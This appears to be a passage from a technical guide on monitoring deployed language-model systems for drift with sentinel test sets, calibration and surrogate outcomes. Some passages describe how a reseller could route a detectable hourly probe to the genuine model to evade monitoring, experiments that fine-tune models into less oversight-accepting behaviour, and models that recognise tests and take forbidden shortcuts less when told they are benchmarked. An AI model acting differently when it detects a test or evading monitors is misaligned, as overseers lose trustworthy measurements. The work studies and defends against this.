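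A detected difference also doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. In a translation experiment, Richter and colleagues replaced a Llama model with one that translated much better, and their test raised an alarm within 100 samples in nearly every run. Their test scores each answer, so a team could see the improvement in the average scores, but it couldn't tell from log-probabilities for the letter "x" whether the model had improved.

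### Triggering the full set with a cheap test

Both *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* and Richter et al. suggest using a cheap test to decide when to run a fuller evaluation. Neither tested the combination, but it makes sense because the cheap test can detect a change and the fuller evaluation can measure whether quality was affected.

1. The team runs the full sentinel set several times at the start and stores the results item by item. It cannot do this after an alarm, because the provider may no longer serve the old system.
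2. A cheap test runs every hour. The team sets its threshold from the endpoint's own normal variation.
3. After an alarm, the team waits for a few more readings to confirm that the change has lasted, then runs the full set several times and compares the answers with the stored ones.
4. If any group of items has declined, the team investigates. If none has, it records the change and gives the cheap test a new baseline.

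The team can treat an alarm like a release date in the statistical model of a moving condition, allowing the condition to jump at that point. A steady score after an alarm does not rule out a decline smaller than the set's minimum detectable change.

If a full run costs $200, running the set every night would cost $73,000 a year. Running it once a month, plus three times after each alarm from the cheap test, would cost $3,000 in a year with one alarm. The saving depends on a strict threshold. Hourly tests at the 5% level would raise so many false alarms that the full runs after them would cost more than the nightly schedule. An endpoint as variable as DeepInfra's would constantly trigger the full set.

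The commercial tracker AI Stupid Level runs both quick and slow tests. As of November 2026, according to its *AI drift detection*, it gives each model two fixed tasks every hour, a coding suite every four hours, and longer reasoning and tool-use suites once a day. The company reports that when it replayed its records with a very large artificial fall, from 100 points to 50, the hourly tasks caught all 22 cases, with a median delay of four hours. The hourly tasks also measure quality, and the larger suites run on a fixed schedule.

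A cheap test sent straight to the API would miss faults in the product built on it, such as those in Claude Code in the spring of 2026. A one-token test can miss a setting that shortens answers without changing how they begin, or a fault that appears only in long conversations. An hourly test will rarely hit a fault that affects few requests. At the initial 0.8% rate of Anthropic's routing bug, one request an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days.

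A test can also miss slow drift, depending on what it compares. If it compares each day with the day before, no single step may be large enough to trigger it, even if the total change over a month is considerable. Comparing every reading with a fixed baseline avoids this, though small changes still take time to detect. When Leshin and colleagues lowered a model's temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, their monitor needed 18 hourly fingerprints to detect the change, while it detected all the other changes they made at the next fingerprint.

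A provider that wanted to hide a change could easily spot a test that requests one token in reply to "x" every hour. Miao and colleagues note that a dishonest reseller could send such requests to the genuine model and all other requests to a cheaper one. Realistic prompts with varied wording are harder to recognize, but they cost more, and each wording needs a new reference sample.

Experiments by Li show that a cheap test can be a poor trigger for an expensive one if it misses the problem. A cheap model judge scored every answer and an expensive one scored a sample, which grew as evidence of a decline accumulated in the combined scores. When the decline was limited to one topic, this method cost 21% to 28% as much as having the expensive judge score everything. It was slower to detect the decline and missed it more often than sampling at a steady rate that cost 43%. Rules that used only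 the cheap judge's scores to decide when to call the expensive one did worse. One called it so often that the cost reached 87% to 89%, and another was never triggered because the cheap judge overrated the answers.

Li's design therefore always sends some answers to the expensive judge, even when nothing looks wrong. Routine runs of the full set serve the same purpose in a two-stage design, and the team should decide how often to run it based on how fast the system could drift in ways the cheap test cannot detect. Months without an alarm justify running the full set less often only if the most likely faults would have triggered one.

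## Validating a set against planted changes

A planted change is a modification of known kind and size that someone makes to a copy of the system to test whether the sentinel set detects it. Tests of log-probability tracking used slightly altered copies of open models in this way, but the method only had to detect a difference. A scored set's score should also fall when the system gets worse, and fall further when the system gets much worse.

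### What calibration involves

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), from September, sets out a procedure for testing techniques that make models cheaper to run. A month later, Kaplan adapted the procedure to measure drift.

The procedure starts with a null test, which compares two runs of an unchanged system. Both runs draw their answers from the same distribution, so the expected difference is zero. This holds even if the judge is biased, because a judge that marks every answer too low does so in both runs. The spread of the differences shows how much two readings can differ when nothing has changed.

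Kaplan also ran a null test on the software that produces the answers. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens at a time and the full model accepts or replaces them. If the full model does this by a strict rule, the output has the same distribution as it would without speculative decoding, apart from rounding, so the scores should not change. During development, this check exposed two defects in the experiment that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality. A team with a sentinel set can run a similar check by testing the unchanged system with both the old and new versions of its test script before adopting the new one.

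If a set's questions are so easy that the system passes them all before and after a fault, the set will pass every null test but never detect the fault. The procedure therefore needs planted changes too. Kaplan used two versions of a model that skipped some of its layers. In earlier runs, these versions had lost 0.59 and 1.05 points on a seven-point scale. Both losses appeared again in the new runs, in the same order, but they were about twice as large. He attributes the difference to a different way of choosing tokens and to the addition of multi-step problems. The loss a planted change causes with one set of questions and settings is therefore only a rough guide to the loss it will cause with another.

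When a comparison finds no change, the team should state how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan reports the smallest range centered on zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. Suppose a score is 1 point below its baseline, with a standard error of 1.7 points. The interval extends 1.645 standard errors either way, from −3.8 to +1.8, so the bound is 3.8 points. A team that would act on a 3-point decline can't yet call this system unchanged. The minimum detectable change, by contrast, describes the test design before anyone has seen a result.

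### Training two models on harmful advice

In the drift study, Kaplan planted changes in two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which doesn't. He fine-tuned them on 6,000 medical questions with answers and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He used eleven shares between 0 and 100% for Qwen, and 0, 75, 90 and 100% for Llama. He kept the questions and the amount of training the same, so only the harmful share differed.

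The control was the model trained entirely on correct advice. Comparing with the original model would have mixed the effect of the planted change with the effect of fine-tuning itself, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. After training on correct advice alone, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests was 19 percentage points lower than the original model's, and Qwen's, with reasoning switched off, was 31 points lower.

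One group of 30 questions tested whether the model would turn down resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task needed ("self-interest"), and another 30 tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified ("oversight"). Each question came in six paraphrases. A third group was 35 harmful requests, without paraphrases, from the public benchmark HarmBench. A larger language model sorted the answers into categories, only one of which counted as aligned. For instance, an answer that hedged about taking extra resources counted as not aligned.

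### How precise the readings were

Kaplan ran null tests on 40 configurations, each a combination of model, training and settings. Each test compared two runs of the same configuration. On self-interest, the two runs were typically about 3 points apart, and the signed differences averaged 0.6 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 tests on self-interest, one on oversight and none on harmful requests. Chance alone would produce about two in every 40 tests.

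Most of the noise came from the models rather than the scoring. When the judge scored 600 answers a second time, it gave the same label to 98.5% of them, and scoring accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability in the analyzed comparisons. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better judge.

These null tests missed the noise between server instances. Readings of the unmodified Qwen differed by up to about 3 points from one instance to another, and some comparisons between training shares used different instances. A team that reruns its set for months will underestimate the noise unless it spreads its null tests over different days and servers.

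The minimum detectable change ranged from 2.5 to 23.3 percentage points across the comparisons that Kaplan reports. The table gives some of these values.

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% harmful advice against control | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% harmful advice against control | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, control against original model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

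With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions, so its answers varied little. Llama did so about 63% of the time, and its answers varied more. Results for the harmful requests were less precise because that group had only 35 prompts, compared with 180 in each of the others.

Published studies of such training often report misalignment rates below 1%. Kaplan calculates that a study would need about 4,000 independent answers from each model to distinguish a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. One well-known evaluation used only eight questions, and asking the same questions many times does not produce independent answers.

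### The same weights with reasoning on and off

With reasoning on, Qwen showed no detectable change in self-interest until 90% of its training answers were harmful. At 75%, its score was 1.2 points below the control, with a bound of 2.9 points. A second training run on the same data gave a bound of 4.3 points.

Kaplan then switched reasoning off and asked the same weights the same questions. He also asked both versions 240 medical questions that he had kept out of the training data.

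| Harmful share of training | Self-interest, reasoning on | Self-interest, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% | 100% |

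The self-interest columns give the difference from the control in percentage points. With reasoning off, the decline grew steadily with the harmful share. The set could not confirm the decline at 25%, where the bound was 9.2 points, but the decline at 75% was clear. Llama, which never reasons, also declined, by 19 points at 75% and 31 points at 100%.

The last column comes from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Kaplan used published code that finds a direction in these numbers associated with a trait, here power-seeking, and measures how far a model has moved along it. The column shows that movement as a percentage of the movement at 100% harmful advice. At 75% harmful advice, both this measure and the self-interest score with reasoning off had moved 71% as far as they did at 100%.

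However, an internal reading cannot serve as the true value for checking a sentinel set. The harmful advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading only about half as much as training on correct advice had already shifted it, even though the correct advice did not make the model's behavior less aligned on self-interest. Activations can show that a model has changed, but judging whether the change is bad requires a comparison with a matched, harmless fine-tune.

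A small amount of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment on the model trained on 75% harmful advice, the self-interest decline was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points when the model could reason for up to 256 tokens. The effect of filler is less certain. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence, the decline was 15 points, compared with 23 without filler in that run.

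He offers three explanations, which may all be partly true. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without it. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the developer's original safety training. Finally, reasoning raises every version's score towards the top of the scale, where differences are harder to see, though this could not hide a gap of 30 points. At 75%, the model's reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers, so it did not seem to be reaching bad conclusions and then concealing them.

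With reasoning on, the self-interest questions could detect a change of about 3 points, compared with about 8 points with reasoning off. Yet the more precise measurement, with reasoning on, missed the planted change. It would have looked better on null tests and sizing formulas, and only the planted change revealed the problem.

The runs with reasoning on contained another sign of change. The original Qwen almost never used up its 8,000 tokens before answering, but the control did so at least once on 30% of the prompts, and the model trained entirely on harmful advice did so on 40%. Kaplan discarded the unfinished attempts and asked again up to three times. He suspects this hid part of the decline, because the decline seemed greater in the longest deliberations. A sentinel set's script should therefore count unfinished answers before it retries them. In this study, the count was enough to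 detect that the model had been retrained, but not to tell whether the training was harmful, since the control also often ran out of tokens.

### A missed change or a correct reading

Whether the set failed at 75% depends on what its score is meant to measure. If every user gets the model with full reasoning, the score was accurate for the behavior it tested. The reasoning setting is part of the deployed system, and with it the model turned down extra resources almost as often as the control did. The medical results are consistent with this, since the model gave harmful answers to only 2% of the questions. But if the score is meant to measure the weights, or every product built on them, the set missed a drop of about 30 points.

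Many services fall between these cases. If 20% of requests reach the 75% model with reasoning off, the average decline across all requests is 0.2 × 30.4 + 0.8 × 1.2, or about 7 points. A sentinel set that runs only with reasoning on would show a decline of about 1 point.

The hidden change can also show up later, without any further change to the weights. Switching reasoning off lowered the control's self-interest score from about 97% to 88%, and the 75% model's from about 95% to 57%. An operator who had tested this switch on the old weights would have expected a drop of about 9 points, not 38. Operators do change settings like this, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default effort.

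Kaplan recommends testing reasoning models with and without reasoning and reporting the difference. For a sentinel set, this means keeping a separate baseline for each setting that users can reach, and running the set in any new setting before adopting it. The runs without reasoning should add little to the cost because they produce fewer tokens.

Reasoning can also make a model look worse. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports results for four earlier Qwen models on three safety benchmarks, and all four misbehaved more often with reasoning on. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter model misbehaved in 23% of cases with reasoning and 8% without. These figures compare levels of behavior, whereas Kaplan measured changes, but they still show that an operator cannot assume in advance which setting is the stricter test.

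### An overall score that did not move

Before the main experiments, Kaplan tried 47 questions covering seven dimensions of behavior on Qwen with reasoning on. After the model was trained entirely on harmful advice, its overall score fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, so the drop could have been chance. Its self-interest score fell by about 18 points and its oversight score by about 16, though the oversight drop was borderline.

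The overall average may have fallen, since the interval includes a drop of 8 points, but a team that looked only at the average would have passed a model trained only on harmful advice. If the seven dimensions had counted equally and the other five had stayed level, falls of 18 and 16 points would have lowered the average by about 5 points, which was within the noise of that run.

Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight for the main study because they had changed most, and wrote new questions for both. On the new questions, self-interest fell by 12 points instead of 18. Some shrinkage was likely, since chance usually accounts for part of the largest changes in a small trial. A team that plants a change to find its most responsive items faces the same problem, so it should measure their sensitivity again in new runs before relying on it.

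### Planting changes in a rented system

A company that rents its model can change the parts of the system it controls, though it usually cannot retrain the model on harmful advice. On a test copy, it can lower the reasoning effort, disconnect a tool, cut off the conversation history or delete a paragraph of the system prompt. It can also reproduce known faults, such as the instruction to keep answers short that Anthropic added to Claude Code in April 2026. If a fault known to have hurt users doesn't change the set's results, the set needs different items.

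The company can also control the size of a planted change by sending some of the questions to a weaker model. Suppose the current model passes 85% of the items and an older one passes 60%. Anthropic's routing bug affected 16% of requests in its worst hour. Sending a random 16% of the questions to the older model should lower the score by 0.16 × 25, or 4 points. A set with a minimum detectable change of 4.8 points would miss this in about one run out of three. The team can raise the share step by step to check whether the score falls as expected and to find the share at which the alarm goes off reliably.

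Each group of items needs its own calibration, because one planted change can affect groups very differently. In a September study, Kaplan compressed a Qwen model by storing its weights in fewer bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. At 4 bits, overall quality stayed within 0.3 points of the original on the seven-point scale. At 3 bits, quality fell by 1.1 points on multi-step math problems but by only 0.1 on arithmetic word problems. A team that tested math only with word problems would have concluded that the model's math was fine.

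### Changes of other kinds

If a set misses a large planted change, it needs repair. Detecting one shows only that the set works for that kind of change, because even a similar change can have a very different effect. When Kaplan replaced the medical advice with risky financial advice, Llama's self-interest score fell by 41 points, compared with 31 for medical advice. Qwen's fell by 6 points with reasoning on, and that drop was no longer significant after he excluded answers that took no position.

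He tested no closed models and no provider updates. Both of his models were small, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and most training shares had only one training run. He considers whether reasoning hides as much in larger models the most pressing open question. All the questions were in chat format and covered three of the eight dimensions he had planned, so the results give little evidence of how the models would act when using tools.

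### Questions that look like tests

Calibration with planted changes also relies on the system treating the set's questions like real requests. This may not hold if the model can recognize that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. A fault that appears only when the model believes it is talking to a real user will not show up in the set's results, however many planted changes the set has detected.

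To check how far this might have affected his results, Kaplan had two model judges rate how likely each prompt was to come from a test. The average rating was 6 out of 7. Across the 30 self-interest questions, those that looked most like tests declined about as much as the others. This is only partly reassuring, because nearly all the questions looked like tests and he had no real users' questions for comparison.

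He also searched the models' reasoning for mentions of being tested. The original Qwen and the versions trained on medical advice mentioned it on 11 to 15% of prompts. The rate rose to 75% when he placed 100 harmful medical exchanges before each prompt, but the self-interest score did not fall. Mentions are a weak measure of whether a model recognizes a test, though. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the activations of six open-weight models differed between test prompts and real ones, but at least 94% of each model's answers to test prompts gave no sign of the distinction.

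Newer models appear to be better at spotting tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Each model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Within each of the three closed-model families, the newest model did best. These figures measure recognition when a model is asked, and a model that recognizes a test may not act on it. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

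When a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior, the test can make it look worse as well as better. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI researchers tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behavior in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse on the test, by 10 to 37 points. Their guesses about its purpose seemed to matter, since they succeeded in 61% of attempts when they inferred that it was about respecting warnings and in 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that the test only approximately matched the real sessions.

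Comparing two readings assumes that the gap between the set and real use stays constant, but a new model may react differently to signs of a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a coding task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, changed little, from 57% to 53%. The post covers a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls the results tentative. If the pattern holds, a team that moved from 5.1 to 5.2 and used an obviously artificial set would measure a larger improvement than its users got.

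A team can plant the same cue in its own set by running the items with and without a line that announces a test. If the scores differ, the model's behavior depends on whether it detects a test. If they don't, the model may behave the same in tests as elsewhere, or it may have detected the test without the line.

Items that resemble real work are harder for a model to recognize as tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took ordinary coding tasks from their institute's use of Claude Code and ran them in a simulated copy of the tool. When they asked Claude models to tell these runs from the real sessions, most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models could still distinguish scenarios that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research from real sessions. A team can therefore disguise ordinary items fairly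 well, but many safety items contain requests that real users almost never make, and these are harder to disguise.

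## Validating a set against outcomes in real use

A team can show that a set responds to a fault by introducing that fault on purpose. To find out whether the score also changes when users' results change, the team needs to measure an outcome in real use, such as the share of requests that experts judge the system handled correctly.

"The set agrees with real use" can mean that models with higher scores also do better for users, or that one system's score changes when its results for users change. Evidence for agreement across models is easy to collect, since a team can test many models in a day. But teams use a sentinel set to track one system for months, so they depend on agreement over time.

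### Agreement across models and agreement over time

Suppose a company runs four assistants, each on a different model. In January it runs the same sentinel set on all four, and experts check a large random sample of each assistant's real requests. The company repeats both measurements in July.

| Model | Sentinel score, January | Success in real use, January | Sentinel score, July | Success in real use, July |
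|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| C | 80% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| D | 90% | 80% | 90% | 70% |

In January the two measures have a correlation of 1. Over the next six months, model D loses ten points in real use while its sentinel score stays at 90%. The set doesn't detect the decline, yet the correlation across the four models in July is still 0.94. If the company pooled all eight pairs of numbers, it would get 0.96 and might conclude that the set tracks real use well.

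The correlation stays high because the models differ by up to 30 points, which outweighs a ten-point change in one of them. The set may measure general ability well enough to rank the models but not test for the cause of D's decline, such as a memory fault in long conversations.

To test agreement over time, the team has to calculate how much the score and success in real use each changed with every release or quarter, then check whether those changes are correlated. Collecting enough data can take a long time. If ten such changes show a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.89, so the true correlation could be zero.

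The outcome is noisy too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the real success rate from 80% to 70%, experts would have to check about 290 random requests before the change and 290 after it. For a fall to 75%, they would need about 1,100 each time. Cheaper outcomes, such as the support tickets about micro1's interviewing agent, arrive sooner but are also affected by things other than quality.

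### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers often cannot wait for the outcome they care about, so they use a surrogate endpoint, a substitute that responds sooner or costs less to measure. For example, they may track blood pressure instead of counting heart attacks.

Under the strict definition in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989), a measurement is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. Prentice turned this into two main criteria. The surrogate must help predict the true outcome, and the treatment must make no further difference to that outcome among patients with the same surrogate history.

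With a sentinel set, a change to the system takes the place of the treatment. A team can write the criteria as a regression:

success in real use = a + b × score + c × (0 before the change, 1 after it)

Prentice's criteria require b to differ from zero and c to equal zero. For model D in the example, b is 1 and c is −10, because a score of 90% goes with a success rate ten points lower in July than in January. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes the same kind of regression for clinical trials and notes a later objection that such a regression cannot support causal claims. A team has the same difficulty if users also started asking harder questions between January and July.

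Prentice considered breast-cancer screening, with a diagnosis of advanced cancer as the surrogate for death from the disease. "Advanced" has to be defined broadly enough that cancers outside the definition carry almost no risk of death, and narrowly enough that a woman's risk after an advanced diagnosis no longer depends on whether she was screened. Similarly, a sentinel set has to cover the failures that hurt users, and a failed item has to indicate as much trouble after an update as it did before.

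A surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Prentice suggested that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a comparison of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of cholesterol drugs, which work by another mechanism. Similarly, a set of single questions may be a fair surrogate for outcomes in real use when a provider replaces the model's weights, but useless when an engineer changes how the product stores conversations.

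Even a perfect correlation doesn't meet these criteria by itself. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) considers surrogates that correlate perfectly with the true outcome within each treatment group but can still mislead about the difference between groups. Suppose an assistant covers five topics, and users' success rate on each is exactly ten points below its sentinel score before an update and exactly 25 points below it afterward. The correlation across topics is perfect both times. If the update also raised every sentinel score by five points, the team would record an improvement even though users' success rate fell by ten points.

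This has happened in medicine, where it is called the surrogate paradox. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes two cases. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trials, drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths from arrhythmia. In a trial on severe sepsis, a drug helped more patients recover from shock within 72 hours, but more patients died.

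A treatment can cause this when it affects survival by a route that bypasses the surrogate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives the example of a drug with a lethal side effect. If the risk grows in proportion to the benefit the surrogate captures, a better surrogate reading may bring no gain in survival. Similarly, instructing an assistant to reply with only the final answer could raise its score on items that a program checks, because the answer is easier to extract, but leave users who needed the explanation worse off.

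Guidance for clinical trials therefore calls for two kinds of evidence. According to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, the surrogate should be strongly associated with the outcome, and a treatment's effect on the surrogate should be strongly correlated with its effect on the outcome. The paper gives one protocol as a weak example because it cites only a correlation between arterial stiffness and later illness. A better example cites a meta-analysis of randomized trials that linked treatments' effects on blood pressure to their effects on cardiovascular events and deaths. A team's closest equivalent is a record of many changes to its system, with both the score and the real outcome measured each time.

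Few measurements could meet Prentice's criteria in full. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls his main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. A team can still use that requirement to consider how large c might be for each kind of change it expects.

A single disagreement between a set's scores and outcomes in real use doesn't prove that the set is invalid. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer-screening trials and found a statistically significant effect on advanced cancer in 76% of them, but on deaths in only 37%. Even a valid surrogate will therefore sometimes show an effect that the data on the true outcome don't confirm. If a sentinel score falls clearly and an audit of 100 requests finds no decline, the audit may have been too small to detect one.

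### Commutability

Medical laboratories have a related concern about their control samples. Manufacturers usually add preservatives to these samples, freeze-dry them or adjust their contents, which can make them react differently from fresh blood with an analyser's chemicals. When a laboratory opens a new batch of chemicals, the control's result may jump while patients' results stay the same. Worse, patients' results may shift while the control's result stays the same. A control is commutable if it responds to such changes as patients' samples do. To check this, the laboratory measures the control and a number of patients' samples with both the old and new batches and compares the shifts.

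A team can put a sentinel set through the same test:

1. The team prepares two versions of the system, the current one and one with a planted fault.
2. It draws a random sample of recent real requests, runs them through both versions, and has experts score the answers without knowing which version produced them.
3. It runs the sentinel set on both versions, often enough to make the noise in the score small.
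4. It subtracts the change on real requests from the change on the set. The set passes for that fault if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within a margin the team chose in advance, and fails if the whole interval lies outside it.

Suppose the margin is five points and the team tries three faults.

| Planted fault | Change on the set | Change on real requests | Difference, with 90% interval | Result |
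|---|---|---|---|---|
| An older model | −12 | −11 | −1 (−4 to +2) | Pass |
| Less reasoning before each answer | −9 | −5 | −4 (−7 to −1) | Undecided |
| Conversation history cut short | 0 | −11 | +11 (+8 to +14) | Fail |

The set would detect a switch to an older model and give a fair idea of the damage. It needs longer conversations to reliably detect a truncated history. When the model reasoned less, scores on the set fell and outcomes in real use got worse, but the scores may overstate the harm. The team can still use the set to detect this kind of fault, but not to measure how much worse the outcomes are for users.

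The real requests take the most work. If the two versions get different results on 15% of them, the team needs about 510 requests to give the set an 80% chance of passing when the set and real use in fact respond equally. The team also has to repeat the test for each important kind of fault.

### Twenty questions after a model upgrade

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested how well a few fixed questions predict a larger result. They studied agents that keep a memory outside the model, so a new model inherits what an older one stored. An upgrade can damage this memory without causing an error message. For instance, when they moved only half of a search index to a newer embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching, the service kept running normally, but accuracy rose by 5 points instead of the 12 that a complete move gave.

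They wrote 48 artificial histories, each with 160 questions about its facts, and used random codes as answers so that no model could know them from training. Two small open-weight models, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen, read the histories from four kinds of memory: the full transcript, passages found by search, notes written by a model, and records in a fixed format.

With the notes, the effect of an upgrade depended on which model replaced which. Qwen's accuracy was 13 points lower with notes written by Llama than with its own, while Llama's was 10 points higher with notes written by Qwen. The two effects averaged close to zero. With the fixed-format records, accuracy hardly depended on which model had written them.

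Goyal and Ray then checked whether 20 of the questions could predict accuracy on the other 140. Across 576 predictions, the correlation was 0.86.

| Predictions for | Average error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| A history not used to calibrate the check | 9 points | 0.0 points |
| A new pair of models | 10 points | 0.0 points |
| A new memory format | 12 points | +3.1 points |

They recommend using the check to rank possible upgrades or reject an obviously bad one, but not to approve an upgrade. Suppose the old system is right 85% of the time and the team will accept a loss of no more than 5 points, so the new system must be right at least 80% of the time. If the check predicts 40%, the team can reject the upgrade, because even an error of 20 points would leave the new system far below 80%. If the check predicts 84%, an ordinary error of 10 points could mean that the new system is right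 only 74% of the time.

The bias on an unseen format makes the new system look better than it is, so approval is even riskier. Mistakenly stopping a good upgrade leads to a delay and a full evaluation, while approving a bad one harms users. Goyal and Ray therefore advise calibrating the check separately for each memory format and running the full evaluation before any approval.

Much of the error comes from the small number of questions. With 20 independent questions and a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of 9 points. Even Qwen's 13-point loss with Llama's notes is only slightly larger than the check's average error, so a loss would have to be larger than that to count as "obviously bad", unless the team averaged the check over many histories.

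The correlation of 0.86 is also evidence of agreement across configurations, not over time. Average accuracy ranged from 34% for one model's inherited notes to 99% for fixed-format records, and a range that wide makes a high correlation easier to get. The 20 questions came from the same artificial histories as the 140, so they show how few questions are needed to predict accuracy on the rest. That is a weaker result than predicting how well an agent remembers what real users told it.

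### Estimating accuracy from live answers

An audit by experts is the most direct check on a sentinel set, but it covers few requests and takes time. The operator can also monitor live traffic, even when the correct answers aren't known, by tracking how confident the model is, how often two models disagree, or how often staff override the model's decisions. If some outcomes arrive early, the operator can extrapolate from them, provided they resemble the later ones.

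Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, estimate accuracy from the model's uncertainty. Despite its name, their method has no fixed questions and works on whatever answers the system produces. At each token of an answer, it takes the probabilities of the 20 most likely candidates and calculates their entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

The entropy is 0.69 if two candidates each have a probability of 50%, and 0.06 if one has 99% and the other 1%. A small program summarizes these values over the whole answer, using figures such as their average, maximum and spread. It is trained on answers that someone has already scored to predict from this summary the chance that an answer is right. Averaging its predictions over many new answers gives an estimate of accuracy on those requests.

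Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested the method on ten mathematics and science benchmarks, with nine open-weight models of 3 to 20 billion parameters. When they trained it on one easy and one very hard benchmark, its average error on the other eight was between 3 and 15 points, depending on the model. Training on two benchmarks of medium difficulty gave errors of 9 to 19 points, so the scored answers need to include both clear successes and clear failures. The estimates for whole benchmarks were sometimes accurate even when the method barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, because errors on individual answers averaged out. An operator therefore can't assume that the method will identify which answers are wrong, even when its overall estimate is accurate.

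Results on conversations were less consistent. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used real users' prompts in 11 categories and had a model judge score the answers. They trained the method on ten categories and predicted the scores in the remaining one, repeating this for each category. For four of the nine models, the predictions correlated with the judge's scores at 0.79 to 0.91. For the other five, the correlations ran from −0.22 to 0.54, and none was clearly different from zero. The smaller Ministral model had the lowest correlation on conversations, although its correlation on the science and mathematics questions was 0.98.

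These tests varied the tasks but kept each model the same, so they do not show whether the estimate would track one system's decline over time. The conversation test also measured each category relative to the others, so it shows that the method can sometimes find the weakest categories, but not that it would detect all of them getting worse together.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro warn that changes to the temperature, the prompt or the answer format can shift the entropy without any change in ability, and they advise retraining the method whenever the serving configuration changes. The method is therefore poor at detecting changes in the system, but it is useful alongside a sentinel set because it can track an unchanged system as users' questions vary. An operator would first have to validate it on its own model and traffic, and many providers do not return the probabilities it needs.

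### When the correct answer changes and the question does not

No method that looks only at requests and answers can detect when the correct answers change. Suppose a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates its assistant. Customers ask the same questions as before, and the assistant gives the same answers just as confidently, so its entropy stays the same even though its answers about the refund period are now wrong.

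Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, demonstrated this with fraud detection, where it can take weeks or months to learn whether a payment was fraudulent. He trained a simple statistical model on the first 30 days of a 182-day dataset of about 590,000 online transactions. For five later periods, he combined signals from the model's scores, its uncertainty and the transaction data into one measure that could be calculated without knowing which payments were fraudulent. He then made artificial changes to the data.

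| Artificial change | Periods in which the signals moved |
|---|---|
| Noise added to three features of the transactions | 5 of 5 |
| Noise added, and some fraud labels changed | 5 of 5 |
| Fraud relabelled as legitimate, features untouched | 0 of 5 |

The model's F1 score reflects both the share of frauds it caught and the share of its alarms that were right. By the last period, the relabelling had reduced this score to 0.008, compared with 0.142 without relabelling. The combined measure was identical in both cases.

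The zero follows from the design. Solozobov left the transactions and the model unchanged, so signals calculated from them could not differ. The experiment shows a logical limit but does not estimate how often such changes happen. In practice, a change in what counts as correct often comes with a change in the requests. For example, customers might start to ask about the new refund rule. The perfect detection rates are also optimistic, because he compared each altered period with an unaltered copy of the same period, which a live operator would not have.

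Solozobov lists four further kinds of signal that he did not test, including disagreement between models and early outcomes. Disagreement would help with the refund rule only if the second model had information about that rule. An early outcome, such as the refusal of a customer's claim on day 20, would reveal the problem directly because it provides information about the correct answer.

A sentinel set has the same weakness when its stored answers are out of date. It would still count "30 days" as correct, and the score would fall only when someone corrected the assistant. Solozobov concludes that operators must check real outcomes at intervals shorter than the longest gap they can tolerate. For the shop, this means that someone who knows the current policy should score a random sample of recent answers, including ones that no monitor has flagged.

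## Recorded cases in which scores and condition came apart

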